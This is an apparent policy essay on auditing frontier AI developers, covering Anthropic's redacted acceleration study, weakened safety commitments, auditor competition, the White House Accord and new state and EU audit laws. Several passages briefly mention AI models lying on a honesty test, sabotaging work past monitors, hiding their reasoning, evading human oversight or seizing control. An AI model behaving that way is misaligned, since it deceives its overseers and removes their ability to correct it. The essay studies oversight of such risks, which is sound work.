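The study still gave the public evidence that Anthropic had understated how much AI was speeding up research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August risk report. Anthropic said publicly that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". ETV Bharat reports METR's verdict that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration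 that was occurring". Nobody outside Anthropic could have known this without an outside reviewer who had read both versions.

The terms of this study were also stricter than those Anthropic announced in October for METR's embedded team. The October terms allow only narrow categories of redaction. McCandlish said the two projects were separate and that the acceleration study began well before the other, so the difference may simply reflect when each project's terms were set. But competitors would also gain far more from knowing why Anthropic's research had sped up than from knowing how many alerts its staff had missed.

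Someone who doesn't compete with Anthropic could check the evidence without publishing it. thezvi suggests that Congress obtain the full report. A government institute with the right technical staff could also read it in confidence and say whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. Readers would still have to trust somebody but would no longer depend on a single team's judgement.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

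Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set out "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, the company would have certain safeguards in place or pause development. An auditor who found that a model had crossed one of these capability thresholds could point to a consequence that Anthropic had already accepted. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the core commitment to pause if Anthropic couldn't meet its safety thresholds.

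In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher reports two explanations from people at Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing a threshold would have required a commercially devastating slowdown while competitors kept building. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

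His argument applies to auditors as well as staff. If a finding can stop the company's main business, managers have a strong reason to keep auditors from seeing the evidence for it. Removing the pause might make managers more open, which would raise a, but it also lets the company carry on more easily after an unwelcome finding, which lowers r. If the change halves r, a must at least double for the audit to be worth as much as before. Nobody has measured either effect, and Anthropic's greater openness to METR later in 2026 had other possible causes.

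The February change followed an earlier one. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety measures, ASL-4, by the time a model reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025 without fully meeting that promise. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had made the 2023 policy outdated, and that its current policy defined the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered detailed tests for warning signs, which were still missing. An auditor checking Anthropic against its current policy could have found full compliance, because the company had changed the policy before the release.

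Other developers kept their rules but interpreted them in ways that let a launch go ahead. Gallagher's organisation, the Midas Project, tracks such cases:

- xAI's framework barred the release of a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing it, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.
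- OpenAI classed GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity, but it acknowledged that its safeguards might not appear to meet its framework's standard. It defended the launch by calling the framework's wording ambiguous.
- Google updated its Deep Think mode and raised its score on a reasoning test to 84.6%, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material improvement. A spokesperson first said that the existing ones applied, then that Google had run additional ones.

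The Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter rules, chose these examples, and the companies dispute its interpretations. The examples also don't show how often a company delayed a launch to follow its rules, which outsiders might never hear about. In each case, though, the company that wanted to launch also decided what its own rule meant. An auditor would have more influence if the company had agreed beforehand to accept the auditor's interpretation.

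Developers do sometimes accept delay. OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, but that followed a publicly known attack, so it is weak evidence of what a company would do about an auditor's private warning. Anthropic's response to METR's November findings will be a better test. McCandlish promised new steps on safety and security and a report on where the company stood against its scaling policy, but he didn't mention a pause.

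### When auditors compete for clients

Auditors can also compete with each other, as they did in Gujarat when factories chose among them. This competition can weaken an audit even if the developer has no competitors. The best evidence on how the number of competing auditors matters comes from car exhaust tests.

New York State leaves emissions testing to licensed private garages. Drivers want a pass, and a garage that gives them one may keep their repair business for years. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 of these garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Each additional competitor made less difference than the one before, but the effect continued up to the sixth. Competition increased leniency more at new garages, which had few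 regular customers, than at established ones. It had less effect on garages whose customers were unlikely to leave.

Bennett and colleagues consider it very unlikely that places with many garages simply have cleaner cars, partly because of a change in testing technology. Cars built before 1996 take a tailpipe test, which a mechanic can manipulate by making a temporary adjustment or testing a different car. Since 2004, newer cars have taken a test that reads faults stored in the car's computer. Competition increased leniency significantly more for the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate. Cheating would produce that pattern, but cleaner cars would not obviously do so. The study is still observational, because garages were not randomly assigned to neighbourhoods.

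Frontier AI audits are very different from smog checks and have a far smaller market, but that small market may offer little protection against competitive pressure, because the first few competitors made the most difference in New York. The result for new garages is also worrying because commercial firms are now entering AI auditing and need their first frontier clients. A new evaluator may agree to a four-day test that an established one would refuse, and a developer in a hurry has a strong reason to choose the new one.

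The tailpipe result suggests a partial remedy when a developer selects its own auditor. Outsiders should give more weight to findings that another team could reproduce, because auditors have less room to be lenient in counting unread alerts in a complete log than in judging whether a safety argument is persuasive.

None of this is an argument against embedding several auditors at once, which the evaluators' open letter proposes. A developer can gain from the differences between three organisations if it admits them all on equal terms. It gets the New York result if it instead interviews all three and hires the most agreeable.

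### Can competition reward a good audit?

Competition can also make companies behave better. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) summarises a study which found that firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety, have lower injury rates, and be more likely to tie executives' pay to environmental and social goals. The study concluded that competition effectively deters corporate misconduct.

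This seems to contradict the emissions study because the customers wanted different things. Drivers benefited from the cheating and suffered almost none of the harm from the extra pollution. Customers who find out about conduct they disapprove of can punish the company by leaving. AI customers are somewhere in between. A bank doesn't want an agent that breaks into other companies' systems, and may pay more for a model with a credible audit. But the bank has much less reason to care whether the developer's unreleased models are safe, and some customers will prefer whichever model refuses the fewest requests.

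Insurers could provide a stronger incentive, because they pay for some of the harm. They could charge a developer less if it had passed an audit in which the auditor had good access, or refuse to cover a developer that had no audit. Investors could likewise take audits into account when they value a company. Both groups would need to distinguish demanding audits from lenient ones. If they treat the two alike, competition favours lenient audits, because they attract the same customers at a lower price.

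METR's acceleration study is only weak evidence that investors don't discourage openness. Anthropic let METR publish a finding that alarmed many people while it was preparing for what could be the largest stock market listing ever. But news that a company's research has doubled in speed may please investors. A finding that threatened Anthropic's sales would have been a much harder test of its openness.

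In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, who are direct rivals, each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and OpenAI published its results that August. A competitor has the skill to find faults and a motive to look for them. But the two companies tested only already public models, so the exercise put no launch at risk and exposed few secrets.

Rules that apply to every developer could remove much of the disadvantage of waiting for an audit. Suppose two developers finish similar models on the same day, and a four-week audit would save each of them $20 million in later failures. A developer that waits alone loses $100 million in sales to the other. If both wait, each loses only $10 million, because customers have no better model to switch to. Neither will wait alone, since that would leave it $80 million worse off. A rule that makes both wait would leave each $10 million better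 off. Each could also profit by launching while the other waited, so somebody has to enforce the rule.

This is roughly Gallagher's argument that Anthropic's original policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic. Several developers seem to accept the reasoning. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Dario Amodei's September call for an industry-wide slowdown, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. The rule would also have to cover any developer, including those abroad, that is close enough to take the others' customers.

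A rule that applies to every company helps less with disclosure than with delays. If every company waits four weeks, their order stays about the same, but if they all publish their methods, the leader gives away more than it learns and still has a reason to object. A rule that companies show their secrets only to auditors would be easier for a leader to accept.

### Three invented cases

The formula can show how these effects combine. The figures below are invented, and they assume that h (the harm avoided) is 1 and ignore costs.

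| Situation | p | a | r | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reform | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.147 |
| Competition | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.054 |
| Competition, with access and duties fixed beforehand | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.294 |

In the first case, the company has already found many of its own faults and is receptive to auditors. In the second, haste doubles the chance of an unknown problem but cuts both a and r by more than half, so the audit is worth about a third as much. In the third, the company agreed on access and on how it would respond to each kind of finding before the race intensified. The auditors are then as effective as they would be during reform, and there is twice the chance of an unknown problem for them to find.

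With these numbers, fixing only one of the two terms isn't enough. If the auditors have guaranteed access but the company has no duty to act, the value is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.126, which is still below the value during reform. The result is the same if the company has a duty to act but the auditors see little.

The third case beats the first only because of the guess that p is twice as high under competition. If p is also 0.6 during reform, the two are equal. This could easily happen after an incident that reveals widespread carelessness, when a company may have many more faults than it has found. But if its own investigators have already found nearly everything and p is below about 0.11, even the unprotected audit during a race is worth more than the one during reform.

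The table also assumes that the same amount of harm is at stake each time. A race might increase that amount, because a dangerous model reaches more users sooner. It might also reduce the amount, because stopping one dangerous model prevents less harm if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous one.

Costs could also change the order. The third case leads the first by 0.147, so if the harm is $100 million, an extra $14.7 million in costs cancels the advantage. A few weeks' delay could easily cost a leading developer more than that. But much of what the company loses in a race goes to its rivals, whose customers still get a model. The delay therefore costs the company much more than it costs the public, so the company may refuse an audit that is worth having.

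Finally, the third case assumes that the company keeps its word even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. Suppose it keeps both promises with probability s and otherwise abandons both. The expected value is then 0.054 + 0.24s, which exceeds the value during reform if s is above about 39%, so with these numbers even a rather unreliable promise is worth obtaining. A promise to pause stayed in Anthropic's policy for about 29 months, from September 2023 to February 2026, and Anthropic dropped it while its competitors were, in Kaplan's words, "blazing ahead."

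## Can audits work before there are agreed standards and binding rules?

Until there are agreed standards, auditors have to decide for themselves what counts as safe enough, and a company can ignore their answer if no rule binds it. Anthropic could likewise drop its promise to pause because no law had required it to make one. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, therefore thinks much of the talk about auditing is premature. Brundage and colleagues want auditing to start now and standards to develop alongside it.

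### Evidence first, or audits first?

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) focuses on loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control or seize it entirely. She argues that companies' claims about this risk are too vague to prove or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. There is also no settled way to measure the risk. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those benchmarks. Even a forecast a few months ahead is uncertain, because AI might suddenly start to improve itself much faster.

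Cotra therefore wants outsiders to produce new evidence instead of verifying what companies say. They would form hypotheses about the risk, find ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as possible. She expects this to help three groups:

- Researchers at rival companies could copy methods that work. They now learn about each other's safety practices mainly from public papers, which often leave out the practical details.
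- Scientists outside the industry could help write standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than company employees from moving fast.
- Readers could judge the evaluators, so a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one.

Cotra wants binding technical standards eventually, across the industry and internationally, but she doesn't think anyone knows enough to write them yet. She writes in a personal capacity, but her employer, METR, carries out investigations of the kind she recommends.

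Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone isn't enough, because companies have good reasons to keep many details confidential and most readers couldn't interpret them anyway. They propose that auditors study the details in private and publish a conclusion, with an assurance level showing how far to trust it. Each conclusion would also list its assumptions and expire if any of them stopped being true. To keep auditors honest, they propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval.

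Cotra's objection is much stronger for some claims than for others, as these invented examples illustrate.

| Claim by a company | What an auditor would need to check it |
|---|---|
| Our filter ran on all customer traffic this year | Complete logs |
| Our monitor catches at least 90% of sabotage attempts of five listed kinds | Permission to plant some attempts |
| Our model can't do a junior researcher's job | An agreed definition of the job, and tests that match it |
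| Our model is very unlikely to undermine human control | A method that nobody has yet |

An auditor could check the second claim by planting 29 sabotage attempts. A monitor that catches less than 90% of such attempts would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 29. But even a perfect result wouldn't show whether the monitor could catch a sixth kind of sabotage that neither the company nor the auditor had thought of. Cotra is right that discovering new kinds of sabotage is scientific work, not verification.

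The two proposals are compatible for most of what auditors could do in the next year or so. Auditors can verify narrow factual claims now and investigate broad ones without declaring that the company has passed. Verification can also make vague claims more precise, as METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report did.

The two approaches conflict over secrecy and staff. By Cotra's standard, Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's acceleration study are a serious failure, because readers can't form their own view. Brundage and colleagues would find the redactions more acceptable, since they expect readers to rely on an auditor who has seen everything. Auditors are also scarce, so a team that spends a month confirming that a filter was switched on can't spend that month investigating whether models hide their reasoning. Cotra's side seems stronger on staff, at least for the few people who can do original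 research on loss of control. Accountants and security engineers could do much of the narrower checking.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main terms. Each company agrees to four layers of control:

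- Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and stop them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
- An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that also assesses whether they work.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

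The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what is intended, so an auditor could truthfully confirm that a weak control works as designed. None of the four layers requires the company to publish the auditor's report.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. The companies may therefore hesitate to agree on anything that would delay a product, even though an agreed standard would be most useful in those cases.

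The signatories face no penalty for breaking the Accord. Trump praised the companies for their "self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*. The Accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time".

Administration officials met the companies on December 3 and set some dates, according to a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for its controls by January 31, 2027. Its board committee "will aim" to meet by the same January date. A company may therefore hire its auditor a month before it finishes the standards the auditor is supposed to check. This odd order could be useful if the auditor can influence the standards, but an auditor that helps write them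 will later be assessing its own advice.

The dates make the promise easier to check, because in January journalists can ask each company who its auditor is. But a company could pass this check by naming a lenient auditor with little access.

### When do companies keep voluntary promises?

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied this question using data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act. Under an Environmental Protection Agency programme, companies could receive lower penalties if they looked for, reported and corrected their own violations. By taking part, a plant signalled that it would police itself. Short and Toffel examined which plants then complied better with the law.

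Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep their promise. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

Surveillance made promises more reliable while explicit threats made them less so, perhaps because a company that signs only to avoid a penalty has what it wants once it has signed. The AI companies signed the Accord under some pressure, after the Hugging Face attack and amid calls for regulation, but we can't tell from the study whether this pressure resembled an explicit threat to a single plant. The surveillance finding is easier to apply, because no public inspector routinely visits AI developers and the Accord therefore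 lacks the condition that made promises most reliable. The finding on poor records suggests that voluntary audits will do least at the companies with the worst safety practices.

The study is observational, and plants that were closely watched may have differed from the others in ways that Short and Toffel could not measure. More importantly, every plant was already subject to a binding law with inspectors and fines. Self-regulation supplemented that law, but there is still little binding law covering most AI developers' safety practices. The study is therefore evidence that promises work better with enforcement, but it can't show how well they work without any.

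### New York City's hiring law

Binding rules can fail too. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that bars employers from using software to score or rank job applicants unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Fines run from $500 for a first violation to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use can count as a separate violation.

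The audit standard is clear but narrow. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by that of the most-selected group. If the tool picks 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio or require the employer to change anything, so an employer with a ratio of 0.2 complies if it publishes the result.

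In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search for these disclosures as a job applicant might. They checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13, under 5% in each case. The rest weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and each employer decides whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt, uses no such tool or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". An employer with a bad result also has a reason to decide that it is exempt, because a published summary could help rejected applicants sue.

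The city did little to check whether companies were complying. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the city department enforcing the law relied on complaints and had received two in two years. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to test how it handled questions about the law, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases.

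The most direct lesson for frontier AI is that a company shouldn't decide for itself whether an audit law applies to it. A law that defines its coverage by computing power and revenue is harder to avoid than one that depends on how much a tool influences a manager. But the Comptroller's result suggests that even a law with clear coverage needs an agency that looks for violations instead of waiting for complaints.

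### Europe's audits of online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act has a stronger audit system. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The audit firm can't charge a fee that depends on the result, and it can't have sold the audited company related services in the previous 12 months. Auditors give an opinion on each duty, which can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Within a month of receiving recommendations, the platform must explain what it has done about them or justify not acting. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for violating the Act.

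The first audits, published in late 2024, covered services such as Facebook, TikTok, X and Google Search. Unlike in New York, companies could not quietly exempt themselves, because the Commission had published a list of the services covered.

The auditors had more trouble with the standard. Some duties are simple to check, such as providing a contact point for users. Others require the platform to assess "systemic risks" to things like public health and elections, and to reduce them with reasonable and effective measures. The Act doesn't say how much reduction is enough. Auditors often measured these duties against definitions and benchmarks supplied by the platform, so the company partly set its own standard. Some also declined to give an opinion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, even though outsiders most needed an independent view of those.

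A second round followed in late 2025. Auditors could now compare a platform's conduct with the previous year's recommendations, so even a poor first audit gave them something to check. Standards also became more specific in July 2025, when the Commission published guidelines on protecting children online. Later auditors can use these instead of a platform's own definition. This supports the view that standards can develop while audits are under way, although the regulator, not the auditors, wrote the guidelines.

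Audits don't appear to have led to the first fine under the EU's Digital Services Act. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million over its paid verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. It had opened the investigation two years earlier, almost a year before the first audit reports came out. The Commission could investigate and punish a company without waiting for an auditor's opinion. No regulator has used equivalent powers over the safety of frontier models.

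### What inspectors added to American financial audits

The United States has required audits of companies that sell shares to the public since the 1930s, but until 2002 the accounting profession largely policed itself. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board sets auditing standards and can fine or bar audit firms. It inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and the others at least every three years. The PCAOB is the model for Brundage and colleagues' auditor of auditors.

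Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, separates the effect of inspections from that of standards by comparing auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. These auditors must all follow the same American standards, but some countries, including China during the years he studied, refused to let the PCAOB inspect them. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients manipulated earnings less. Countries that admitted inspectors may have differed in other ways, so the comparison is not as good as an experiment. Still, it suggests that a standard has more effect when somebody checks the auditors who apply it.

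Inspections also changed who did the audits. *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the Act. They were of lower quality than the small firms that stayed, and the auditors who took over their clients were more likely to warn that a company might fail. AI auditing has only a few dozen organisations, so strict oversight might remove the weakest but could also leave some developers with nobody to hire. This is a reason to expand the field while introducing inspections.

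The board found that in 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024, the firm hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, down from 46% a year earlier. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because the board tends to select risky ones, and a poorly supported opinion can still be correct. But these auditors fell short despite having detailed standards, decades of experience and inspectors checking their work. Auditors of AI developers have none of these yet, so many of their opinions will probably be poorly supported too.

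### The law at the end of 2026

As of early December 2026, no American law in force required a frontier developer to undergo a safety audit. The most important measures differ in what they require and when.

| Measure | Who it applies to | Outside review | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that sign its safety chapter, for their most capable models | Independent evaluators test models, with exceptions | Published July 2025; the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law since August 2026 |
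| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Annual audit of compliance | From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies |
| California SB 813 | Organisations that want the state to recognise them as verifiers | Criteria for recognition, but no duty to have an audit | Signed September 9, 2026 |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law | Registration and independence rules for auditors | From January 1, 2029, under the law as signed |
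| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety frameworks and incident reports, but probably no audit | From January 1, 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | AI developers, if Congress passes it | Independent third-party evaluation | Only a bill |

The EU code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A signatory can skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it searches early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds none. The second exception is reasonable for a small field, but it means a shortage of evaluators weakens the rule. The code also provides for tests of models, not an audit of the whole company.

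Sources disagree about whether New York requires audits. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that the state requires one audit when a developer becomes large enough to qualify. But Cooley (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) compare the state laws in detail and find no audit requirement in New York's law or in California's earlier frontier AI law, SB 53. The law firms are more likely to be right about what a statute requires.

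The proposed FRONTIER Act would add internal risk management and corporate governance rules to outside evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring. If passed, it could create the national standard that OpenAI and California Governor Gavin Newsom have called for.

#### Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require annual audits of frontier developers. Its law, signed on July 6, 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large developer must publish a safety framework that sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, protects the weights of unreleased models, and covers internal use, including the risk that a model will evade human oversight. Cooley explains that the auditor must assess whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, examine its internal controls, and report any material deviations. Within 30 days of receiving the audit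 report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version and give the report to a state agency and the attorney general.

This addresses some problems with voluntary audits, because the company can't decline the audit or keep the whole result secret, and the auditor must be free of specified conflicts of interest. But the company still writes most of the standard. Akerman, another law firm, compares the approach to securities law, because the state requires disclosure and doesn't judge which models are good or bad. If a developer weakens its framework before an audit, as companies have done before releases, the auditor could still find that the developer complied with it.

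The technology industry group TechNet argued against an audit requirement, saying auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" (WTOP News). Cotra makes a similar point, that safety claims are too vague to verify, but uses it to ask for more outside investigation. TechNet's objection is weaker for much of what Illinois auditors will check, such as whether the company completed a risk review before using a model internally.

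Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers* that the state has ordered audits from a profession that doesn't yet exist. The 18 months between the signing and the first audits give that profession some time to form. The order may also help create it, since few people would have reason to train as auditors without a firm date.

An annual audit is slow for this field. Twelve months between audits, plus a month to publish, is more than twice the six-month safety buffer Greenblatt had in mind. The delay matters less for subjects that change slowly, such as governance. Illinois also requires large developers to send summaries of their internal-use assessments to the state agency, normally every three months. This is close to the quarterly reporting Greenblatt prefers, except that the summaries go to officials instead of the public.

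Only the attorney general can enforce the law. According to Latham & Watkins, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's sales, and the leading developers earn far more. In the earlier invented example, a company that waited alone for an audit was $80 million worse off, so a fine of this size wouldn't persuade it to wait, though the damage to its reputation might.

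#### California

California regulates auditors but doesn't require audits. Under AB 1405, auditors must register with the state before they can check an AI system for compliance with state law. They can't evaluate their own earlier work, and they must keep their records for at least ten years. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* adds that they can't assign someone who, within the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. This rule is stricter than the evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, but its 12-month period is much shorter than PNAS's 48 months. Under SB 813, the state can recognise some organisations as independent verifiers. Developers don't have to hire one, but they have a reason to, because an audit can help reduce their liability for harm.

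Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing and California might end up with different ones. This is a fair concern about technical tests, since a developer could face several incompatible versions. It is less convincing against rules on registration, record-keeping and conflicts of interest, which don't depend on how anyone measures a model's danger.

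Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued an executive order that moved some deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier companies. Illinois requires audits and California will have a public register of auditors, but neither state will have both. Either could add what it lacks by copying the other.

Lawsuits are another way to scrutinize AI developers. In its November lawsuit against OpenAI, California can seek internal documents and testimony that a company would never volunteer to an auditor. But litigation is slow and looks mainly at past harm, and much of the evidence may stay sealed. A settlement could also require regular audits, as Facebook's 2012 settlement did. The assessments that followed were weak, which is a reason for any such settlement to specify what auditors must test themselves.

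### Weak standards now or better ones later?

A weak standard can be worse than none if companies treat it as the definition of safety. They build their procedures around it, auditors learn to check for compliance with it, and both then have a reason to oppose changing it. Customers may also stop asking questions once a company has passed. The danger is greater when the companies write the standard themselves, as the White House Accord expects them to.

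Waiting for standards also leaves dangerous problems unchecked, and nobody gains the experience needed to write better standards. Financial auditing developed partly through its failures. In 1938, investigators discovered that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had invented about $19 million of its $87 million in reported assets. Its auditors had followed normal practice, which didn't then include looking at the goods in a client's warehouses. In 1939, the profession made it standard to observe inventories and confirm debts with customers. Accountants could have thought of these checks earlier, but the failed audit made the gap hard to ignore.

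Adopting a weak audit standard now could prevent some harm while a better one is developed, but it may also delay the better one. Suppose the weak standard would prevent 30% of the harm from AI each year, and a good one, which will take three years to develop, would prevent 70%. Over those three years, the weak standard would prevent harm equal to 0.9 of a year's total. If companies' attachment to it then delays the good standard, each year of delay would allow 40% of a year's harm that the good standard would have prevented. In this example, starting early is better unless it delays the good standard by more than two and a quarter years.

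That result assumes that the danger stays constant. If the yearly harm triples after the first three years, each year of delay allows additional harm equal to 1.2 times the original yearly harm, and the break-even delay falls to nine months. Getting stuck with a weak standard therefore does much more harm when the technology is becoming more dangerous. However, early audits may produce evidence that brings the good standard forward, and then there is no trade-off. Cotra's proposal would make this more likely, because others can learn little from an audit whose evidence stays secret.

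Legislators can reduce the risk of getting stuck with outdated technical standards by giving them an expiry date. For example, a required test for sabotage could lapse after 18 months unless a public body reviewed and renewed it. Auditors should also be free to report that they can't reach a conclusion. If the law makes them choose between pass and fail on loss-of-control risk, they will have to guess when the evidence is inconclusive, and a company will usually be able to find an auditor who guesses in its favour.

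Rules about how audits are conducted can be firmer from the start because they don't depend on unsettled science. Legislators already know enough to require that developers keep complete logs, that someone other than the developer choose the auditor, that a public body recheck a sample of the auditor's work, and that the developer answer each finding by a deadline. If Illinois added such rules before 2028, its first auditors could do useful work even while they disagreed about how likely a model is to escape human control.
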